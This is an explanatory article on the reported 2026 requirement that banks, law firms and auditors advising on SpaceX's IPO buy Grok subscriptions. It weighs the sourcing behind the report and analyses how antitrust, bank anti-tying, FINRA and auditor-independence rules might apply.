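# Musk's demand that SpaceX's IPO advisers buy Grok subscriptions

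## SpaceX, Grok and the planned IPO before April 2026

In early 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On 3 April The New York Times reported that Musk was making the firms that advised on the sale, including its bankers, lawyers and accountants, subscribe to Grok, an AI chatbot that SpaceX had owned since February.

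### Who works on an IPO

A company planning an IPO in the United States has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 consists of the prospectus, which describes the company and the terms of the offering. SEC staff check the S-1 for missing or unclear disclosure and send comments, and the company revises it until the staff declare the registration effective and the sale can go ahead. The staff don't judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that their review doesn't guarantee that a prospectus is complete or accurate. The company and the people who help it prepare the document are responsible for that.

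The underwriters are the investment banks that buy the new shares from the company and resell them to investors, which carries some risk. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, the underwriters had to buy every share in the main offering if they bought any. In practice, banks line up buyers before they commit. They ask clients how many shares they want and at what price, and record the answers in the order book. The underwriters who run this process, called bookrunners, use the order book to recommend a price to the company, and they help decide who gets shares.

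That last power is valuable when an IPO is popular. SEC staff note that most of the shares often go to the underwriters' institutional and wealthy clients, who buy at the offering price and gain if the shares jump on the first day. So a bank on a sought-after deal can offer shares to its best customers as well as earn fees. Its incentives conflict slightly, since a higher offering price raises its pay but a lower one pleases the clients who buy the shares.

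An IPO needs two sets of lawyers because the company and the banks face different risks. The company's lawyers draft the registration statement, handle the SEC's comments and give an opinion that the new shares are valid. The underwriters' lawyers negotiate the banks' contract with the company. They also test the claims in the prospectus, since investors can sue both the banks and the company if those claims are false. At SpaceX, the banks had to pay for the shares only if their own lawyers first approved certain legal matters.

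An auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them, which the company prints in its prospectus. SpaceX used PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose opinion covered the three years to the end of 2025. The company pays its auditor, but the auditor has to remain independent because investors rely on its opinion of the accounts.

### The underwriting fee and the over-allotment option

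The underwriters' pay is normally a discount. They buy each share for a little less than the public pays and keep the difference, which works out as a percentage of the money raised. On moderate-size American IPOs the usual figure is 7%. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who maintains the tables in *IPO Statistics*, found that it stayed there from 2001 to 2024. ("Moderate" here means roughly $39 million to $157 million in 2025 dollars, going by the definition under Ritter's chart *Gross Spread for Moderate Size IPOs, 1980-2025*.)

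Suppose a company sells 5 million shares at $20 each, which brings in $100 million from investors. With a 7% fee, the underwriters pay the company $18.60 a share and keep $1.40, or $7 million in all.

Most underwriters also get an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the IPO price, typically for 30 days. The *5110. Corporate Financing Rule* of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokerages, limits the option to 15% of the shares in the main offering. In the example, that is 750,000 shares. The underwriters sell these to investors at the start along with the rest, so they owe investors 5.75 million shares but have bought only 5 million from the company, and still have to obtain the other 750,000.

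If the share price climbs to $25, the underwriters would lose money buying on the exchange, so they exercise the option. The company receives another $13.95 million and the underwriters earn another $1.05 million in fees. If the price falls to $17, they let the option lapse and buy the 750,000 shares on the exchange. They sold those shares at $20, so they make $2.25 million, and their buying helps to hold the price up. Either way, the investors get their shares, and the underwriters have some protection if the price falls in the first week.

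SpaceX's option was the standard size, at 15%, or 83,333,333 shares on top of 555,555,555. Unusually, the underwriters agreed to take no fee on the extra shares.

Underwriting fees on very large offerings are usually much lower than 7%. But on an offering of $75 billion, the upper figure in press reports in March 2026, each percentage point is worth $750 million to the banks. FINRA requires the prospectus to describe every item of the underwriters' pay, so what the banks receive eventually becomes public.

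### How SpaceX came to own Grok

Musk founded xAI, the company that makes Grok, in 2023, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. At that point Musk held xAI, SpaceX and the social network X (formerly Twitter) as separate businesses. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026.

Those dates come from SpaceX's own filing, so they are reliable, but the price is a little less certain. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) describes $1.25 trillion as a reported valuation of the combined company. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), SpaceX gave employees the combined figure in a memo, and people familiar with the matter split it into $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reports that SpaceX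 paid 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share, with xAI's stock at $75.46, which implies a SpaceX share price of about $527 at the time. Musk controlled both companies, so these figures were not negotiated between independent parties.

Some coverage of the Grok purchases in April still described Grok as the product of a separate Musk company. The name xAI survived, but it had referred to a part of SpaceX since 2 February. Advisers who bought Grok after that date were therefore paying the company that was about to list, rather than doing a favour for another of Musk's businesses. Their subscriptions counted towards the revenue they were helping to present to investors.

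SpaceX reports Grok's revenue as part of its AI segment, which also includes X and the AI data centres. Because Musk had controlled all the companies throughout, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had always been combined. On that basis, SpaceX put the AI segment's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion, out of $18.7 billion for the whole company, and its operating loss at $6.4 billion. The whole company had an operating loss of $2.6 billion that year, so without the AI segment it would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The public could not see this information until May. The segment's revenue includes X's, so it doesn't show how much Grok earned, either overall or from businesses.

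### What Grok was, and what it sold to businesses

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Like its rivals, it answers questions, writes text and code, and works through documents. SpaceX markets it as a "truth-seeking" model and treats its link to X as its main distinction, since Grok can draw on the roughly 350 million posts people publish there each day as they appear. By SpaceX's count, some 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of December. That figure includes people who used Grok inside X or in its separate app, whether or not they paid.

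Individuals who wanted more could pay for one of three tiers: SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok or SuperGrok Heavy. Software developers could connect their programs to the models through the Grok API, and government agencies had a separate product, xAI Gov. The natural products for a bank or a law firm were Grok Business and Grok Enterprise. xAI announced both in *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025) on 30 December 2025, about three months before the events of April.

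Grok Business was for small and medium-sized teams and cost $30 per user a month, or $360,000 a year for a firm with a thousand users. TechRadar's *Elon Musk goes all-in on SMBs with new Grok Enterprise and Business* noted that this matched the price of ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's equivalent product. Subscribers could search their company's Google Drive through Grok and get answers with links to the source documents, and xAI promised never to train its models on their data. xAI suggested using Grok to search a "data room", the collection of confidential documents that parties share during a deal, to analyse legal papers or build financial models. IPO advisers do this kind of work routinely, so they might have wanted the product.

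Grok Enterprise was for larger organisations. It added IT controls such as logging in through the company's own system and managing accounts centrally. Customers could also buy Enterprise Vault, which kept their data separate and encrypted it with keys that the customer held. Banks and law firms have strict duties of client confidentiality, so they would probably have looked at Grok Enterprise first. It had no list price. xAI asked interested companies to get in touch, and TechRadar reported that it set the price customer by customer. An outsider therefore can't tell from a bank's spending on Grok Enterprise how many employees it covered, or whether the bank paid more than another customer would have.

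The launch also came at a bad time, as users of the public version of Grok were producing sexualised and otherwise manipulated images of real people without their consent. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok Business and Enterprise* reported that minors were among those affected and that regulators were scrutinising the matter. The article also raised the question of whether xAI's internal safeguards were good enough for a business to trust. Grok entered 2026 with a large consumer audience and a competitively priced business product, but it had little time to build a record with cautious corporate buyers before the IPO got under way.

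### The confidential filing and the advisers

By late March, SpaceX executives were planning to meet prospective investors in the weeks after Easter for an offering that could raise as much as $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Plans April Investor Briefings as IPO Questions Swirl* (2026). On 1 April, people familiar with the matter said SpaceX had submitted its draft registration to the SEC, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) reported. They expected a June listing, which would put SpaceX on the market before the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The valuation under discussion was $1.75 trillion, and $75 billion would be more than three times the size of the largest previous American IPO, according to Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Files Confidential IPO* (2026).

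These reports relied on anonymous sources at the time, but later information supported them. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gave the same date for the confidential filing, and the June amendment listed 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or almost exactly $75 billion.

A confidential filing lets SEC staff start reviewing a draft before the public can see it. SpaceX's filing became public on 20 May, seven weeks after the company submitted it. Until then, including when The New York Times published its report, outsiders had no prospectus to check for who was working on the offering or on what terms.

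The advisers identified in early April were five banks (Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley) and two law firms, Gibson Dunn and Davis Polk. In the June amendment, SpaceX listed 23 underwriters and named those five banks as the "representatives" that negotiated the offering price with the company. Gibson Dunn acted for SpaceX and Davis Polk for the underwriters.

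The banks had other business with SpaceX. Morgan Stanley had advised it on buying xAI, and affiliates of all five banks were lenders or administrators on a short-term bridge loan that SpaceX had signed on 2 March.

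## The New York Times report of 3 April 2026

The New York Times published its report on a Friday, two days after SpaceX submitted its draft registration to the SEC. The news site The Slop lists the headline as being about "Big Banks Seeking a Piece" of the IPO, but the Times reported that Musk was requiring "banks, law firms, auditors and other advisers working on the IPO" to subscribe to Grok.

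The Times' wording below is taken from other outlets. Brodkin (2026) quoted the article at the greatest length in *Elon Musk insists banks working on SpaceX IPO must buy Grok subscriptions*, on the technology site Ars Technica. Mishra summarised it for Reuters the same day and added responses from the banks. The number of people behind each claim comes from the technology site TechSpot and from Boing Boing's *Musk makes banks buy his crappy chatbot if they want in*, a blog post that is hostile but quotes the key sentences in full. These accounts differ on one detail about the money and otherwise match.

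### Who told the Times what

| Claim in the Times | People the Times cited |
|---|---|
| Musk required advisers on the IPO to buy Grok subscriptions | Four |
| Some of the banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok | Three of the four |
| Those banks had started integrating Grok into their IT systems | Three of the four |
| Musk asked the banks to advertise on X, but pressed this less | Two |
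| SpaceX left the advisers' names off its confidential filing | One |
| xAI had reported about $1 billion in annual revenue from its AI operations | One, who had reviewed the financials |

The three people who described the spending were among the four who described the requirement, so the Grok story has about four sources. The Times explained that they "were not authorized to speak publicly about confidential discussions", as Boing Boing quotes it. That suggests they were in the talks or close to them, but doesn't show whether they worked for a bank, a law firm or SpaceX. Their accounts would be strong evidence if they worked at four different banks and each took a call from Musk's team, but four colleagues at one bank might all be repeating the same conversation. The Times' reporters presumably knew whether the sources had heard the demand themselves, and readers have to trust them on that.

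Four people is a respectable number of sources for a story about confidential deal talks, and the Times was careful about which of them supported which claim. According to TechSpot, the Times had also reviewed financial documents showing that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, took in roughly $8 billion in 2024. But for the Grok purchases, all of the accounts mention people and none mentions a contract, an invoice or an email.

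The claims also differ in scope. The requirement covered every kind of adviser, but the agreement to spend tens of millions covered only "some of the banks". The Times did not report that any law firm or auditor had bought Grok or agreed to. In a separate passage, it named five banks and two law firms that it expected to work on the offering, but it didn't identify any of them as a Grok customer.

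The claim about IT systems is probably the most useful one for testing the story. Hardly anyone would know if a bank signed a contract with a client and never used the product. But large banks usually run security and legal checks before they give new software access to client data, and those checks involve many employees, so other reporters had a decent chance of finding out whether the integration had happened. "Integrating" is a vague word, though, and could mean a trial for a few dozen staff or a connection to the bank's internal documents.

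Musk also "asked the banks to advertise on X" but "was less adamant about that request", according to the passage Brodkin quotes. The Times gave no sum, and the accounts of its article mention no bank that had bought advertisements. Advertising on X would have added to the revenue of the same AI segment as Grok subscriptions, so the two requests were partly interchangeable for SpaceX. Yet Musk reportedly insisted only on the subscriptions. He may have cared more about having banks as customers than about the cash.

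The $1 billion figure gives some support to that reading. If xAI's AI operations earned about $1 billion a year, $30 million from banks would add only 3%. The person who had reviewed the financials told the Times that xAI did not split this revenue between consumers and businesses, so the percentage increase in business sales alone is harder to judge, but it could have been much larger. City AM's *Musk turns SpaceX IPO into sales push for Grok* noted that Grok had seen limited uptake among corporate customers, and that placing it inside major financial institutions gave it a direct route into that market.

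### Responses in April

The Times got no response from Musk or from a SpaceX spokesman. Mishra contacted both again, without a reply, and also asked the five lead banks for comment. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America declined, and Morgan Stanley did not immediately respond. Brodkin contacted SpaceX and promised to add any comment to the article, which carries none. The financial news service Benzinga also got no comment from SpaceX for *Elon Musk Leverages SpaceX's Record IPO To Force Banks Into Grok Subscriptions* (2026), published the next day. None of these accounts mentions a response from the law firms or from SpaceX's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, or an attempt to get one.

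Very little follows from the banks' silence. Banks rarely discuss a client's live deal, and 3 April was Good Friday, when the American stock markets were closed. A bank would probably have declined to comment whether it had just signed a Grok contract or had never heard of the demand.

Musk's silence is slightly more informative, because he sometimes contradicts the press. In December 2025, when several outlets reported that SpaceX was raising money at a valuation of $800 billion, he wrote on X that this was "not accurate", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Denies $800 Billion SpaceX Fundraising, Remains Silent On IPO* (2025). He did not dispute the reports that SpaceX was planning an IPO for late 2026, which turned out to be broadly right. On the day of the Times report, he posted on X 18 times to promote Grok's latest software update, TechSpot reported.

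On the other hand, companies that have filed for an IPO have to be careful what they say publicly about the offering. SpaceX hadn't filed in December, but it had by April. Musk's lawyers may well have told him to say nothing, whether the story was true or false. His failure to deny it is therefore only weak evidence that it is true.

### Later confirmation

The best independent support came on 13 May from Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot* (2026). It reported that xAI had recruited several Wall Street firms with ties to Musk's businesses to test Grok, as part of a push to raise revenue before the IPO. Bloomberg's own anonymous sources said Morgan Stanley and the asset manager Apollo Global Management had begun using Grok internally, alongside other companies' models. They also named the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, and Bloomberg reported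 that some banks had signed up.

This confirms a fair part of the Times' story. At least one of the five lead banks was using Grok, other banks had subscribed, and the IPO was driving the sales effort. But "recruited" and "test" are milder than "requiring", and Bloomberg's account of the recruitment doesn't describe Grok as a condition of working on the IPO or support the figure of tens of millions. Apollo and Valor weren't among the advisers the Times had named, and if firms outside that group were taking up Grok because of their ties to Musk, some of the banks might also have done so without an explicit condition.

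On 20 May, the day SpaceX's registration became public, Bloomberg Law's *Goldman CEO Slides Into Musk’s DMs During Bid to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026) described how hard the banks were courting Musk. It reported that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, had worked with his staff on a direct message to Musk on X while the bank was campaigning to lead the offering. It said the message helped highlight Goldman's commitment to Musk and his businesses, including xAI. Bloomberg again cited unnamed people. Its account shows a lead bank treating support for Musk's other businesses as part of its pitch, but it does not show that Goldman bought Grok.

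Hirsch's *Wall Street goes gaga for Elon Musk's SpaceX*, published in the Times in early June, described the 23 banks and brokerages that Musk had hired for the offering and the rocket ships in Goldman's lobby. The article neither repeated nor corrected the Grok claim. This probably means only that it was about something else, since a newspaper that had lost confidence in an earlier story would normally correct it directly.

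No public denial by Musk, SpaceX or any of the banks has come to light, nor has a correction by the Times. Nobody has confirmed the requirement on the record either.

### How much, which banks and for how long

The Times wrote that some of the banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok. It is unclear whether that amount is for each bank or for all of them together, and what period it covers. If three banks signed three-year contracts and the figure was $30 million, they would pay $30 million in total if it was the combined value of the contracts, but $270 million if each bank owed that amount every year.

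The accounts differ on the period the spending covers. In Mishra's summary, the banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars "a year", but those words don't appear in the Times' sentence as Brodkin and Boing Boing quote it. Reuters may have used a different version of the article or another passage in it, or someone there may have inferred an annual figure because firms usually renew subscriptions annually. The annual reading is plausible, but it's safer to treat the period as unknown.

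The Times did not name the banks that had agreed, but "some" of the five presumably means two to four. Morgan Stanley is the most likely to be among them, given what Bloomberg reported in May, though a bank can use Grok without having promised to spend tens of millions on it.

It also isn't known whether the 18 underwriters that had joined the original five by June had to subscribe. Many of them had smaller roles and could expect smaller fees, so a large Grok contract would have made less sense for them. Musk may have dropped the demand for these banks, scaled it down, or applied it to every bank at a price that depended on its role.

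### A requirement or strong pressure

Strictly, a requirement means that an adviser who refused to buy Grok would not have got the work, or would have lost it. Strong pressure means that Musk made his wishes very clear and the banks thought it unwise to refuse, though nobody had settled what would happen if they did. The two are hard to tell apart from outside as long as every bank agrees, because a bank certain it would otherwise be excluded signs the same contract as one that only wants to stay on good terms with Musk.

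If an adviser had refused to buy Grok subscriptions and then lost its role, that would settle whether buying them was a condition of working on the IPO. So would a written condition, for example in an engagement letter, the contract in which a company hires a bank. An account from a named person who heard Musk or a deputy set the condition would also be strong evidence. None of this evidence is public. The Times' report, as other outlets relayed it, doesn't mention any adviser who refused or lost a place, or indicate whether anyone wrote the condition down.

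The main evidence for a requirement is the testimony of the four people, along with the Times' use of the words "requiring" and "insisted". The sources also presented Grok as compulsory and advertising on X as something Musk wanted but would let go. This strengthens the evidence, because sources who were simply annoyed by a pushy client would probably have described both requests in much the same way. People who draw that distinction have usually thought about which requests they could safely refuse.

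One reason to think the pressure was strong is that the banks already wanted to please Musk. The Times observed that before a major IPO "banks find ways to ingratiate themselves" with the company and its chief executive. By Mishra's account all five banks were already active bookrunners, but TechSpot reported that they were still negotiating over which of them would lead, a role with more prestige and the largest share of the fees. Buying Grok may have been a way for a bank to move up the list, and refusing might have lowered its rank without removing it from the deal.

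It's also unclear how far Musk could have carried out a threat. He could have dropped one bank and kept four, but he could hardly have dropped all five while preparing the largest IPO ever, so the banks could probably have resisted together. Still, each bank had a reason not to refuse first, because the others might agree to buy Grok and divide its share of the fees, which the Times expected to total more than $500 million. This is an inference from the banks' incentives, and no source describes them discussing it. If it's right, the demand could have worked as well as a real condition even if Musk had no firm plan to enforce it.

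The evidence supports the claim that Musk presented the purchases as compulsory and that at least some banks complied. It doesn't establish that he would have excluded a bank that refused, so "reportedly required" is a fair description. Even if he would not have done so, the demand would be unusual. City AM judged that it went further than typical IPO arrangements.

### How retellings changed the story

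Most outlets had no sources of their own and rewrote the Times report, and some changed the story in the process. The body of Engadget's *Banks working on the SpaceX IPO reportedly have to subscribe to Grok* correctly attributes the spending to some of the banks, but the line under the headline omits "some". After listing the five banks and two law firms, the writer adds, as an open guess, that "we can probably assume that all of them are currently installing Grok". A hurried reader could easily think the Times had reported seven new customers for Grok.

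Particle.news' *Musk Links SpaceX IPO Roles to Grok Purchases and X Ad Buys* presented the advertising request as a condition too, attributing to the Times the claim that advisers had to buy both Grok subscriptions and advertisements on X to be considered for the work. The Times' sources had distinguished the advertising request from the Grok demand, and that distinction is one of the better reasons for believing that the Grok demand was firm.

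MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs* made a more serious error by replacing the advisers with investors. Its headline also presented advertising on X as a demand, although the article quoted the Times' line that Musk was less adamant about it. The confusion may have arisen because underwriters technically buy the shares. But the Times did not report that the final investors had to subscribe to Grok, a rule that would have affected a far larger group and attached a condition to buying the shares themselves.

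Other retellings were milder. BTW Media wrote in *Musk ties SpaceX IPO talks to Grok AI adoption* that Musk had "asked" the banks to subscribe and that they were "being encouraged" to engage with his other companies. Benzinga kept the mandatory condition but gave the spending as "millions annually" instead of tens of millions.

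## Whether the law allows such a demand

No US statute forbids a company from asking its advisers to buy its products, and on the reported facts the demand on the banks was probably lawful. The demand on the auditor is harder to judge because the SEC restricts an auditor's dealings with a company whose accounts it examines. No court is known to have ruled on the Grok purchases, so how each rule would apply to them is an inference. These conclusions also assume that Musk did require the purchases, because a bank's voluntary purchase of a client's software would raise hardly any legal question.

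### Tying and reciprocal dealing

SpaceX was the banks' customer, and it reportedly hired them on condition that they bought something from it. Lawyers call that reciprocal dealing, which Judge Becker (1998), in *Brokerage Concepts v. US Healthcare Inc (Part II)*, summarized as "I'll buy from you, if you buy from me". TechSpot described Musk as "tying" SpaceX's bankers to his AI venture, which is fair in everyday English, but in antitrust law tying means selling one product only to customers who also buy another.

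The label doesn't fit perfectly, because underwriters also buy the new shares. A plaintiff could therefore argue that SpaceX sold its shares only to banks that also bought Grok, which would be a tie. That argument probably wouldn't change the result, since the appeals courts that have compared the two practices have mostly judged them by the same test.

The Supreme Court's main decision on reciprocal dealing is *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965). Consolidated owned food plants and a network of wholesale and retail food stores, and in 1951 it bought Gentry, a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic. Many of Consolidated's suppliers used those ingredients, so it encouraged them to buy from Gentry. Gentry's president admitted that its main competitor had the better product, yet Gentry's share of onion sales rose from 28% to 35% by 1958. Its share of garlic sales fell from 51% to 39%. Justice Douglas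 wrote that reciprocity brings "an irrelevant and alien factor" into the choice between products, and the Court upheld the FTC's order that Consolidated sell Gentry.

That reasoning describes the worry about Grok quite well, but the case was about a merger. The government had to show only that the purchase of Gentry would probably reduce competition, which is easier than proving that a particular deal broke the law. The same argument would be weak against SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk already controlled both companies and could have made the demand without combining them.

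Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result in *Consolidated Foods* but wanted a closer look at which suppliers were vulnerable. He thought Consolidated couldn't pressure processors with famous brands, such as Armour and Swift, because it needed their products. Smaller processors depended on Consolidated to get their products into stores, and most of them moved some of their buying to Gentry. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan seem more like Armour than like a small processor, although they wanted SpaceX's business more than Armour wanted to please one wholesaler.

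Later courts worked out a test for reciprocal deals themselves. In *Betaseed v. U and I*, the only sugar beet processor within reach of Washington's growers also sold beet seed. From 1975 its contracts committed it to buy only beets grown from its own seed, or from other seed it had approved, and it never approved any. Growers cancelled $287,675 of orders with a rival seed company. Judge Alarcon (1982) held that courts should treat coerced reciprocal dealing like tying, and sent the case back because the facts were in dispute. On that approach, a plaintiff has to show four things:

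1. The defendant really did link two separate products.
2. There was some coercion.
3. The defendant had enough power in the first market to restrict competition in the second.
4. The amount of trade affected in the second market was "not insubstantial".

A plaintiff who proves all four doesn't have to show that competition suffered. The defendant can still win by showing that the condition served a legitimate purpose and that no less restrictive method would have worked. Without proof of market power, the plaintiff has to use the "rule of reason" and prove actual harm to competition in the second market.

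Underwriting and chatbots are plainly separate products, and the Times' four sources are evidence of a link between them. Coercion also depends partly on power, since Alarcon allowed courts to infer it when a powerful company gets many others to accept burdensome terms. So most of an antitrust case against SpaceX would depend on how much power it had as a buyer.

### SpaceX's buying power and the trade in chatbots

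*Brokerage Concepts* is the case with the most similar facts. U.S. Healthcare, a large health insurer, ran a network of pharmacies for its members. Gary's, a small pharmacy chain near Philadelphia, wanted to add a new store to the network. U.S. Healthcare held up the application until Gary's replaced the firm that administered its staff health plan with a U.S. Healthcare subsidiary. One executive admitted at trial that the intention was to let Gary's "hang". The jury awarded the replaced firm $200,000, plus $1 million in punitive damages.

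The appeals court threw out the antitrust verdict. U.S. Healthcare's members bought at most 25% of the prescriptions in the area, and Becker noted that no court since *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984) had inferred substantial market power from a share below 30%. In that case, Justice Stevens found no violation where a hospital with a 30% share required patients to use its chosen anaesthesiologists. Gary's also belonged to at least 40 other networks. If U.S. Healthcare had market power because Gary's stood to lose its customers, each of the other networks would have had it too.

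SpaceX would have a similar defence. The expected fees from its IPO exceed $500 million, but they are small compared with everything companies pay investment banks for share sales, bond sales and merger advice. A plaintiff would want a narrower market. The narrowest is SpaceX's own IPO, where SpaceX was by definition the only buyer, but the court in *Brokerage Concepts* rejected a similar approach when the plaintiff tried to count only U.S. Healthcare's members.

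A plaintiff would have a better chance with a market limited to American IPOs in 2026. The offering was so big that SpaceX might have accounted for a large share of the money raised that year, though a smaller share of the fees. SpaceX could reply that a company lists only once, and that brief demand doesn't give it lasting power over banks with thousands of other clients. It would probably win that argument, though a court could more plausibly disagree here than on any other part of the antitrust analysis.

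Courts make an exception for customers who are "locked in" because switching would cost them too much. By April the banks had lent SpaceX money and had presumably put months of work into the offering, so they stood to lose by walking away. But that loss would have come from giving up one client, and it wouldn't have prevented any of the banks from working for another.

The amount of trade affected is the easier element for a plaintiff to prove. In *Betaseed*, the processor didn't dispute that it was large enough. Tens of millions of dollars of Grok subscriptions would almost certainly be enough, even after adjusting for half a century of inflation.

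Under the rule of reason, the same sum looks small because a court would compare it with the whole market for business AI. xAI is a minor seller to companies, yet its AI operations alone reportedly took in about $1 billion a year. In *Brokerage Concepts*, the large pharmacy chains that gave in to U.S. Healthcare offered its insurance to staff alongside other insurers' plans, so the court saw no sign that rival insurers had lost access to the chains. Similarly, Bloomberg Law reported that Morgan Stanley used Grok alongside other companies' models. If the banks added Grok and kept their existing AI suppliers, it's hard to argue that the purchases shut out xAI's rivals.

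The Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without meeting every part of the test for a private suit. It did so in the 1930s, in cases that Alarcon summarised. In one, a meatpacker that shipped huge amounts of freight told railways to buy equipment from manufacturers it controlled or lose some of its freight business. That is closer to the Grok demand than a merger is. But these precedents are very old, and Justice John Harlan wrote in *Consolidated Foods* that the evidence there would not have supported a case under the Commission's general power over unfair competition.

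### Extortion and interference with contracts

The firm that lost Gary's business also alleged extortion, which can include threats of economic loss. The court rejected that claim too. It treated the threat to exclude Gary's from the network as hard bargaining, because Gary's had no legal right to a place there and both sides had received something of value. Banks have no legal right to underwrite an IPO either. Commercial bribery laws also fit poorly, because they mainly cover paying an employee behind the employer's back, and the money for Grok went to SpaceX itself.

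One claim survived in *Brokerage Concepts*. Under Pennsylvania law, a company can be liable for interfering with a competitor's contract if it uses "wrongful means", and the court thought a jury could find that using power in an unrelated market qualified. It ordered a new trial on that point. Similarly, if a bank cancelled a contract with another AI company because of Musk's demand, the AI company might have a state-law claim against SpaceX. This is probably the most realistic private lawsuit, but it requires a cancelled or lost contract, and nobody has reported one. State laws on this also differ.

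### The anti-tying rule for banks

Congress passed a separate rule on tying for banks in 1970. It is stricter than general antitrust law because its wording doesn't require proof of market power. The U.S. Code's *Certain tying arrangements prohibited; correspondent accounts* bars a bank from making a loan, selling property or providing a service on condition that the customer takes something else from the bank or its affiliates, provides them with something extra, or avoids their competitors. It has exceptions for traditional banking services such as loans and deposits.

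Each of these prohibitions begins with "A bank shall not". Congress was concerned that a company that needs credit would accept almost anything a lender asked for. SpaceX isn't a bank, and a customer setting conditions for its banks is the reverse of that situation.

The statute could also have mattered if a lead bank had refused to take part in SpaceX's bridge loan unless SpaceX gave the bank's securities arm a role in the IPO, because that condition could have been an illegal tie. No source reports such a condition, and the banks were competing so hard for the work that it seems unlikely any of them could have imposed one.

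### Underwriters' pay

FINRA's Rule 5110 covers underwriters' pay and terms in public offerings. It binds FINRA's member firms, which include the banks' securities businesses, and forbids unfair or unreasonable terms. It defines underwriting compensation as payments and benefits that the underwriters receive, from any source, for their work on the offering. A Grok subscription is a payment by the underwriters, so on its face it isn't compensation and doesn't count towards the total that FINRA reviews.

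Suppose a bank earns $80 million from the offering and spends $10 million on Grok. Under Rule 5110, its pay is still $80 million. If the bank had no use for Grok, it has in effect accepted $70 million. But the rule protects companies and investors from underwriters who take too much, and a bank that hands back some of its fee doesn't cause that problem.

The demand would be more awkward legally if SpaceX had given the banks a special discount on Grok, because the discount could be a benefit they received in connection with the offering. It would also be more awkward if the two sides had raised the underwriting fee to cover the cost of Grok, because SpaceX's own money would have come back to it as AI revenue. The underwriters would have had to report the higher fee, and SpaceX would have had to consider whether its accounts and prospectus should reflect the reason for the increase. There is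 no reported evidence of either arrangement.

FINRA Rule 5131 bars FINRA members from threatening to withhold IPO shares to extract excessive compensation from investors. FINRA has no equivalent power over a company that uses its IPO to extract purchases from underwriters, because the company isn't a member.

### The auditor

Nobody has reported that SpaceX's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), bought Grok, or how it responded if Musk's team asked it to. The legal question is what would have happened if PwC had agreed.

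Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, contains a general test of auditor independence and a list of specific restrictions. Under one restriction, an auditor isn't independent if it has any direct business relationship, or a material indirect one, with the company it audits or with people who can influence the company's decisions, such as its senior officers. The auditor may still provide professional services to the company and be "a consumer in the ordinary course of business".

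The consumer exception exists because auditing would otherwise be impractical. Large accounting firms need software, phones, flights and electricity, and they audit many of the companies that sell these things. If PwC had tested several chatbots, liked Grok and bought 1,000 seats of Grok Business at the list price, it would have been an ordinary consumer, and nobody would have had much reason to object.

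A purchase that Musk required is different, because the firm would be buying at least partly to keep a client. Rule 2-01 doesn't define "ordinary course", so PwC could argue that it paid the normal price for a product its staff used, and that its motive was irrelevant. The SEC could answer that ordinary consumers don't risk losing a major client if they choose another brand. The SEC's answer seems stronger, especially if the firm bought far more than it needed. For example, an auditor would struggle to explain paying $18 million a year for 50,000 seats at the list price if only a few hundred people ever logged in.

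In the best-known precedent on software, an SEC administrative law judge found in 2004 that Ernst & Young had compromised its independence from PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. The two had promoted their services together, and Ernst & Young had paid PeopleSoft royalties on a product built with its code. The judge barred the firm from taking on new public-company audit clients for six months. That relationship was much closer than buying Grok for internal use, which would involve no joint business of that kind, so the case doesn't settle the matter. But it shows that the SEC is willing to punish a large firm over commercial dealings even when the accounts aren't false.

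Even if the consumer exception applied, PwC would have to pass the general test of auditor independence. An auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the firm couldn't judge the accounts objectively. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor checking its own work, puts the auditor in a management role or makes it an advocate for the client.

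A Grok subscription would come closest to creating a conflicting interest. The payment matters less than what the auditor would learn about its client from the demand. Auditors already depend on their clients for fees, which the rules accept, and a few hundred thousand dollars spent on Grok would hardly add to the pressure. But an auditor sometimes has to tell a chief executive that the company can't count certain revenue. If the auditor has just bought a product it didn't want because it was afraid of losing the account, an investor could reasonably wonder how firmly it would hold out on the revenue.

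The purchases would also appear in figures that the auditor examines. A subscription bought in early 2026 would have come too late to affect the audited accounts in the prospectus, but it would have counted toward the AI segment's 2026 revenue, which PwC would audit next if it kept the job. The sum would be tiny compared with the segment's total, but it would still be odd for an auditor to check whether its client's sales were genuine when it was itself a reluctant customer.

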